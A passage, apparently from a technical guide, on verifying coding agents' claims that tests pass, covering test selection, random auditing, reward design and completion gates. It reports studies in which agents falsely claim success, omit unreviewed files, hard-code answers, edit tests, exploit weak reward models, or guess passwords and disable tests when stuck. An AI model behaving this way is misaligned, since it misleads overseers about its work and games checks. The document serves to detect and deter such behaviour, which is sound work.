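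Selection improves further if it ignores edits that cannot change what the program does, such as a reworded comment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this on 1,150 versions of 23 projects. Their method chose 42% fewer tests than Ekstazi and 32% fewer than STARTS, two existing selection tools, and took 34% and 29% less time, respectively, with no loss of safety.

These savings are smaller than the 85% in the invented example. With a 44% cut, running the selected tests for 10,000 claims would take 2,240 core-hours, and running the full suite for a random 20% of claims would bring the total to 3,040.

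Records of which files each test uses miss dependencies outside the repository, such as a package version, a database or a web service. They also miss new files. If the shop's program loads every file in a folder of discounts and the agent adds a file with a mistake in it, no test has a record of using that file, because it did not exist when the checker made the records.

The record may also be incomplete or out of date. An older system at T-Technologies combined records of which code each test runs with rules written by the company's developers. It selected 43% of the tests and caught only 21% of the failures. Plyusnin and colleagues point out that such records need constant updating and typically don't cover settings files. A checker should run the full suite whenever a change touches settings, packages or any file the records don't cover.

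### Selecting tests with a learned predictor

A predictor ranks tests by how likely they are to fail after a given change. T-Technologies' predictor is trained on two months of nightly test results. Its inputs for each test are how often the test failed recently, which files changed, how often people edit those files, and how close the files are to the test in the project's folders. The checker then runs the highest-ranked tests.

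| Tests run at T-Technologies | Time for the whole process | Failing tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| All | 202 minutes | All |
| Top 15% | 36 minutes | 95% |
| Top 0.8% | 7 minutes | 26% |

The smaller selection did much worse in real use than in the company's experiments on past data, where the top 0.8% caught 60% of failures. The times also make the predictor look better than it is, because Plyusnin and colleagues now leave out compiling and repeated runs of failing tests. When they first measured everything, the predictor ran fewer tests than the older system but took longer, because it picked more tests that failed and the company reruns every failing test several times.

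The 95% is a share of failing tests, and one failing test is enough to contradict "all tests pass". A mistake that breaks several tests is therefore easier to catch than the figure suggests. If a predictor missed each failing test independently 5% of the time, it would miss all three tests broken by one mistake only once in 8,000 cases. In practice, tests of the same feature have similar records, so the predictor tends to miss them together.

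A predictor trained on test results also needs a history of failures, which a new or small project does not have. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) proposes learning from the tests that developers edit in the same commit as the code. This method needs no old test results, so flaky failures cannot distort its training. Both kinds of predictor learn from the project's past changes, and an agent may break different things than the project's human developers did. The company also found that its predictor gets worse when a new part of the app has no history.

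Choosing tests for each change should work better than SWE-bench's fixed short list, which let some wrong repairs through, but the checker can confirm this only by running the full suite on some claims. In the example, about 40 of the 2,000 claims with a full run would be false, and a selection that catches 95% of false claims would miss about two of them. If it missed ten, it would need fixing.

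### Reusing results and changing the order

Hashes like those of Tiwari and colleagues, which cover a module and everything it depends on, also let a checker reuse a test's stored result until the hash changes. This is called caching, and it misses the same changes as recorded dependencies do, because the checker keeps using the stored result when something the hash does not cover changes. One example is the security warning that made one of Holloran's passing changes fail.

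If a flaky test passes by luck, a cache will keep returning that pass until the test's dependencies change, so the checker should let cached results expire. It must also keep the cache where the agent cannot write to it.

**Stopping at the first failure** can settle a false claim without running the rest of the suite, but it saves little overall because most claims are true and a passing suite must run in full. If 200 of the 10,000 claims are false and the failing test comes halfway through the suite on average, stopping early saves 40 of the 4,000 core-hours. It saves more when a trainer grades code with hidden tests and half of the attempts fail.

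Stopping early also loses evidence. A flaky test or an old failure can end the run before it reaches a new failure, and the checker then can't compare the full list of failures with the baseline. Cuadron and Gupta at first stopped each series of requests when an agent broke a test that had been passing. They later went back and ran every such series to the end.

**Starting with the tests the agent named** is the quickest way to check its report. If the shop's agent reports "6 passed" for the file of delivery tests, the checker can rerun that file in a few seconds. But this order saves compute only if the checker skips the rest of the suite after a pass, and the checker would then miss any failure in the tests the agent chose not to run.

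### Predicting results without running tests

Sun and colleagues trained a language model to replace the test runner. It reads the task, the correct repair, the agent's changes and the test code, then predicts the report a runner would print and gives a verdict of pass or fail. They trained it on reports from real test runs and compared its verdicts with real runs on SWE-bench Verified.

The larger of their two versions was right 77% of the time. It identified 81% of the solutions that passed, and 78% of the solutions it predicted would pass did so, which implies that it identified about 73% of those that failed. These rates are far too low for judging claims. If 200 of 10,000 claims were false, it would flag about 145 false claims and 1,890 true ones, so only one flag in 14 would be right.

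Access to the correct repair is a large advantage that a checker of ordinary work doesn't have. Agents under training can also exploit a weak predictor. When Sun and colleagues used a version of the predictor that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the predictor wrongly accepted. With the reasoning version, training stayed stable, and the trained agent solved 55% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, graded by real tests.

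Predictions seem more useful alongside real test runs. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a model that scores an agent's work without running anything. Using these scores together with real test results as the reward in training raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points compared with rewards from tests alone.

A predictor could choose which claims to rerun. The table compares the policies on the same 10,000 claims. It assumes that a false claim fails every rerun, that selected tests catch 95% of false claims, and that the predictor is as accurate as the larger model from Sun and colleagues. It leaves out start-up, repeats and the predictor's own compute.

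| Policy | Core-hours | False claims missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Full suite for every claim | 4,000 | 0 |
| Selected tests for every claim, full suite for a random 20% | 1,400 | 8 |
| Full suite for the claims that the predictor flags | 814 | 55 |
| Selected tests for every claim | 600 | 10 |
| Full suite for a random 20% | 800 | 160 |

Test selection gives the best results for the compute it uses, if it catches 95%. Random checking alone misses most false claims, but it is useful as a deterrent because an agent cannot predict which claims the checker will pick.

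### How many claims to check at random

Suppose an agent's tests have failed, and it can either admit this or write "all tests pass". Say that admitting it scores 0, that a false claim nobody checks gains g, and that a false claim the checker catches loses L. If the checker tests a random share c of all claims and recognises every false one, a false claim scores on average:

(1 − c) × g − c × L

This is below 0 when c is greater than g / (g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 20%. At 20%, a false claim gains 0.8 × 1 and loses 0.2 × 4 on average, so it scores the same as an honest admission. Above 20%, the honest admission scores higher.

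If a check catches only a share d of false claims, the chance of being caught is c × d, and the checking rate has to exceed g / (d × (g + L)). When checks catch 80% of false claims, the 20% becomes 25%. The required rate depends heavily on the penalty and on the quality of the check:

| Loss when caught (g = 1) | Checks catch every false claim | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
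| 0 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | No rate is enough |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |

The top row matters because many rewards have no penalty. Together AI's reward was 1 for passing the tests and 0 for anything else. That works when the trainer tests every attempt. But if a caught false claim and an honest admission both score 0, the agent loses nothing by making a false claim, however often the trainer checks. A trainer who checks only a sample has to score a caught false claim below an honest admission. If the training procedure caps penalties at 1, a planned penalty of 4 becomes 1 and the required rate rises from 20% to 50%.

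The derivation assumes that the agent compares average scores, but training adjusts a model according to the scores its attempts happened to receive. With a loss of 99, checking slightly more than 1% of claims should be enough in theory. But if an agent makes 100 false claims and the checker tests each with a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that it catches none, and training then rewards all 100. More frequent checks with a moderate penalty give a steadier signal.

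It also assumes that the agent can't tell which claims the checker will test. If a trainer saves compute by checking fast suites often and slow suites rarely, the agent may learn that it gains from false claims in projects with slow suites. The trainer then needs to check each group of projects at a rate above the threshold.

The share of false claims that a check catches can fall during training too. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model becomes more capable, because the model learns to exploit the reward's gaps. If the share caught fell from 80% to 30%, the required rate would rise from 25% to 67%. The trainer can watch for this by planting submissions with known false claims and counting how many the checker catches.

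The derivation covers only deliberate false claims. An agent that missed a failure because it read only the last lines of the output did not weigh a gain against a loss. Penalties may still teach it to read more carefully, but the threshold isn't an estimate of how many checks that takes.

These limits affect the plan that combines selected tests with full runs for a random 20% of claims. The selected tests catch most false claims, but only a full run reveals a failure outside the selection. With g = 1 and L = 4, 20% is exactly the break-even rate for such claims, so an agent that learned which tests the selection omits would lose nothing on average by lying about them. Raising the rate to 30% would make those false claims unprofitable and increase compute from 1,400 to 1,800 core-hours.

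## Acting on the verdict in training and in accepting work

A trainer can make the checker's verdict part of the reward, and a developer can use it to decide whether to merge the agent's work or send it back. Both need to treat the test result separately from the accuracy of the agent's report.

### Scoring the tests and the report

Suppose a trainer reruns the online shop's 40 tests and gives 1 point if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The trainer can also score the agent's report, adding 0.2 points if it matches the rerun and deducting 0.8 if it does not. The table shows the agent's score from the tests alone, with the total including the report score in brackets.

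| | Agent reports that all tests pass | Agent reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass in the rerun | 1 (1.2) | 1 (0.2) |
| Tests fail in the rerun | 0 (−0.8) | 0 (0.2) |

If the reward depends only on the tests, an agent whose tests fail gets 0 whatever it writes, so training does not reward it for admitting the failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent claimed success in 35.6% of them and admitted failure in 43.5%, and the benchmark gave both the same reward.

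In the training that *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, an attempt earns full marks only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, but a failed attempt earns partial credit for the tests it passes. An agent gets that credit whether or not it mentions the failures, so partial credit does not reward honest reporting.

With the report score, an agent whose tests fail gets 0.2 for saying so and −0.8 for claiming success. An agent that truthfully reports passing tests gets 1.2, so an agent gains nothing by failing on purpose. That would change if the trainer raised the reward for admitting failure to 1.2 or more.

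The report score also affects an agent that has not run the tests. If it thinks the code has a 60% chance of passing, a claim of success scores 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2 on average. Writing "I did not run the tests" scores 0 because it makes no claim about the result. Claiming success scores better only if the chance of passing is above 80%, so the agent does better to run the suite first. A trainer who checks only a sample of claims needs a larger penalty to get the same effect.

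Some contradicted claims don't deserve the penalty. If the agent's log shows a complete passing run on the final code, the agent described its run truthfully. The trainer can then withhold the point for the tests without deducting anything for the report.

### Scoring an undetermined verdict

An undetermined verdict gives the trainer no information about the agent, but scoring it 0 can still affect training. Many training procedures compare each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same task. If that average is 0.7, a 0 discourages whatever the agent did, even if the only problem was that a container failed to start. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, therefore reports a failed set-up explicitly instead of recording zero reward. The trainer should repeat the check and, if there is still no verdict, leave the attempt out of training.

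Leaving out attempts with undetermined verdicts creates a loophole. An honest failure earns 0.2, below the average of 0.7, so training discourages it, but an attempt that makes the test suite hang has no penalty. The baseline run mostly closes the loophole, because an attempt counts as a failure if the suite finishes on the old code but hangs on the new. The trainer should also track the rate of undetermined verdicts, because a rise during training may mean that agents are learning to cause them.

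### Training models to report accurately

Few published experiments reward accurate reports directly. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), small models learned by reinforcement learning to say whether code was buggy or correct. The experiment varied a reward ratio, which was higher when reporting a bug paid more relative to bluffing. The results for a coding model with 3 billion parameters were:

| Reward ratio | Buggy code reported as buggy | Correct code reported as correct |
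|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Below a ratio of 1, the model stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 3, it called more than half of the correct code buggy. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, followed the same pattern. Even at the best ratio, training barely improved the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to tell buggy code from correct code, and mostly changed how readily it reported a bug. An agent that can run tests has an easier job, because it only has to report a result it has seen. Still, the experiment shows that a badly chosen reward can teach a model to give the same answer every time.

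*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used fine-tuning, or further training on examples, instead of a reward. In the examples, GPT-4.1 occasionally answered a factual question wrongly and then admitted the mistake when asked. The trained model was then given other tasks with a hidden objective and pressure to conceal it, and it tended to confess the details when questioned. Because the examples included wrong answers, the training lowered the model's accuracy on those questions by design. It also taught the model to confess when asked, but users need it to disclose problems in its reports unprompted.

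Rewarding a model for admitting failure on some tasks may not make it do so on others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI had trained an earlier model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. They gave three later GPT-5.6 models sets of files to review. In 219 of 300 runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 205 of those (93.6%) it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. There was no version of GPT-5.6 without such training to compare against, so it is unclear whether the training helped. File reviews also differ from test runs, which end with a printed result.

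A rerun is a better source of reward than a model that reads the report. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge model scored answers against a list of requirements. As training went on, the model being trained increasingly wrote that its answers met the requirements even when they lacked the requested derivation, and the judge could give those answers high scores.

### Giving agents a way to report a problem

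A reporting tool, like the option to flag a task in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, gives an agent an honest way to finish when a test is faulty. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems from *EvilGenie* with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected valid answers. The agents had a tool for reporting the problem to an independent authority, a written policy against editing tests and hard-coding answers, both, or neither. Each model tried each problem five times in each condition, for 360 attempts per condition.

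| Condition | Attempts with cheating | Hard-coded answers | Edited test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 32 | 22 |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 |

Together, the two measures cut test tampering by more than half, but they worked better against hard-coded answers. The policy alone removed three quarters of the hard-coded answers but only a third of the test edits. With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the other two, both Gemini models, made all 15 remaining test edits. The share of problems solved barely changed (50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both).

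The reports were also useful, since 153 of the 154 agents filed named the actual fault. Agents with only the tool used it in 16.4% of attempts, and adding the policy raised that to 26.4%.

Gomez did not train the models, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last under a reward. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the tool's effect can't be separated from that of the advice. The study used only nine problems, and the three OpenAI models, which lacked a text-editing tool, made only one of the 95 test edits. Gomez also counted every test edit as cheating, although the submitted solution was correct in 70 of the 95 cases.

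*Knowing When to Stop* tested a similar tool on repair tasks blocked by a fault in the environment, such as source files that the agent could not edit. Without the tool, the agent took an unsafe step, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, after it had seen enough to know it was stuck in 3.89% of runs, compared with 0.68% with the tool. The share of runs that used all 80 permitted steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

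The tool also had drawbacks. In ten runs, agents handed over an empty repair when the fault would have cleared on another try. The reports nearly always described the obstacle well, but 35.7% left out some of what the agent had already done or verified. A form with a field for the test command and its result would probably help.

Sometimes an instruction is enough to make an agent disclose cheating or avoid it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks with impossible tests, and in 55 runs the agent passed by adding a special case for the test. When asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the agents named the special case in all 55 reports. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. Adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to Sonnet's instructions cut its cheating from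 22 of 60 tasks to one. Ghosh warns that such sentences may stop working under training pressure, and that an agent may disclose less when it is trying to please the report's reader.

### Side effects of scoring reports

A penalty for false claims can lead agents to make vaguer claims or none. Among the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues examined, Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in only 8 of 82 but did not mention the gap in 54 others. Claude Opus 5 always addressed its coverage but falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 61. A penalty only for explicit false claims would favour Grok-4.6, although 76% of its incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% for Opus 5. A trainer can reduce this problem by requiring a test result in every report and scoring a missing one below an honest admission.

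Agents may also run fewer tests, since an agent that truthfully says it ran none cannot be wrong about the result. None of these experiments measured whether that happens. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, includes a safeguard that would help. It scores the final summary separately, but replaces that score with a penalty if the model skipped a required tool call. Developers training coding agents could make the project's test command a required call.

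Scoring reports can give an agent more reason to tamper with the tests. In the payoff table, an agent that would otherwise bluff about a failure gains 1 point by tampering with the tests until they pass. With the report score it gains 2, because it also avoids the penalty. LEGO-RL recorded test-file edits at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before it introduced defences, which include withholding the tests until grading and undoing any edits to them.

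*The Verification Horizon* reports a larger set of countermeasures. The Qwen team filtered out training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

False alarms penalize honest agents. At the accidental failure rate used earlier, correct code fails 4.9% of single reruns, so a true claim earns 0.951 × 0.2 − 0.049 × 0.8, or about 0.15, on average. That is still better than making no claim about the tests. If the trainer raised the penalty from 0.8 to 4, the average would fall slightly below 0, and an honest agent would do better to say nothing. Repeating failed runs before scoring the report is therefore more useful than a harsher penalty.

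### One message and one repair round

Developers can also send the verdict back to the agent so that it can fix its work. In the main experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents worked through chains of 20 requests without learning whether any had failed. On average, the ten models' final code passed every hidden test in 51% of chains.

Cuadron and Gupta then added one message whenever hidden tests were failing after any of the first 19 requests. In a new conversation, they repeated the request, told the agent that external verification had failed without saying which test, and let it make one repair. Average completion rose to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3.

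The repairs also broke tests that had been passing, and the share of chains where this happened at least once rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent had to work out again how the code worked before fixing it. The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

Repairing the mistake removed nearly all the later harm. In an earlier version of the experiment, which kept the whole chain in one conversation, GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 28.2% of the time if the mistake remained, 5.1% if it had repaired the mistake, and 4.3% if the previous request had passed the first time. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help.

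Naming the failing tests worked better than repeating the bare message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when it was told which tests had failed, compared with 16.8% after one round of the bare message and 28.8% after four. It also broke a passing test more often (in 12.0% of rounds, compared with 7.2%), because it changed more code. A rerun that records each test by name already has this information, so a checker should send the names and error messages with the verdict.

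These gains are a generous estimate of what an ordinary rerun would achieve, because the message came from hidden tests, which catch mistakes that the agents' own tests miss. A checker that reruns only the visible tests would report fewer failures.

### When the message is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much harm false alarms do. They ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 on 100 chains each, with one continuous conversation per chain. The agent received the usual message after every failed request and, with a fixed probability, after each correct one. A chain counted as complete only if every request passed, after a repair if necessary.

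| Chance of a false alarm after correct work | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed | GPT-5.6, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| No messages at all | 49% | 44% |
| 0% | 64% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 58% |
| 20% | 58% | 54% |
| 30% | 61% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 49% |
| 50% | 53% | 47% |

A false-alarm rate of one in ten did little harm, but a rate of one in two removed most of the benefit. About 98% of the needless repairs left the code passing, but at the highest false-alarm rate they used about a third of all model calls.

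The agents almost never disputed a false alarm. GPT-5.6 resubmitted its correct code unchanged after 1.4% of them, and GPT-6 Astra after 0.7%. In a first attempt at the experiment, files listing the false alarms were left where the agents could read them. GPT-5.6 read at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of chains, and in that version it resubmitted unchanged code after 11.3% of false alarms. Agents may therefore need evidence about the failure before they will defend correct work.

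False alarms do more damage when each repair starts in a new conversation. At a false-alarm rate of one in ten, needless repairs broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model. When half of its correct requests were followed by a false alarm, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67 of 100 chains, compared with 76 when every message was accurate and 69 with no messages. A checker should therefore repeat a failed run before reporting it to the agent.

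### Checks before an agent may finish

A completion gate is a check that runs when an agent tries to finish. Zhang and colleagues tested eight kinds on seven models, using tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Some gates prompted the agent to inspect its changes or run checks, and others rejected its work and prompted it to continue. The agent always had to check its own work, so none of these gates was a rerun by a separate checker.

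Average success changed modestly, by +0.7 to +6.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by −0.5 to +6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Gates that rejected the work were among the most effective, especially when they rejected it early enough to leave time for repairs, but they raised the cost to 1.5–1.8 times that of a normal run. After a rejection worded as a message from the user, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. This sometimes helped, as when MiniMax-M2.5 found that its search pattern for log files missed dates that came before the network address, and fixed it. In the Git server task, however, Kimi-K2.7-Code's extra testing spoiled the published pages.

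Reviews by a separate, cheaper model did better. The reviewer read the task and the agent's changes, ran its own checks, and returned its findings for the agent to act on. Success rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the normal cost, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, at 1.00 to 1.04 times the normal cost. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had translated a COBOL program into Python and passed its own checks. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original record format had no room for. The agent reproduced the error and fixed it. Zhang and colleagues recommend such reviews over gates that ask an agent to recheck itself.

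A reviewer's findings are most useful as leads for the agent to test. A gate that decides whether work can be merged needs stronger evidence, because the models that reviewed finished code for Cuadron and Gupta judged it unreliably. A rerun provides that evidence for the tests it covers. If the verdict is "contradicted", the gate returns the work with the command, the failing tests and their output. If it is "undetermined", the checker repeats the run and then asks a person, without telling the agent that it failed. If it is "confirmed", the work goes on to code review.

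The gate should also limit the number of repair rounds. When Cuadron and Gupta repeated the bare message to GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, no round after the fourth repaired more than another 3% of the mistakes, and over 40% remained after eight rounds. When the limit is reached, a person should look at the request as well as the code.

Finally, a gate should accept a report that discloses a test failure that predates the agent's changes, if the baseline run confirms it. Otherwise agents have a reason to undo correct behaviour to pass outdated tests, as Claude Fable 5 did on the lkml project.
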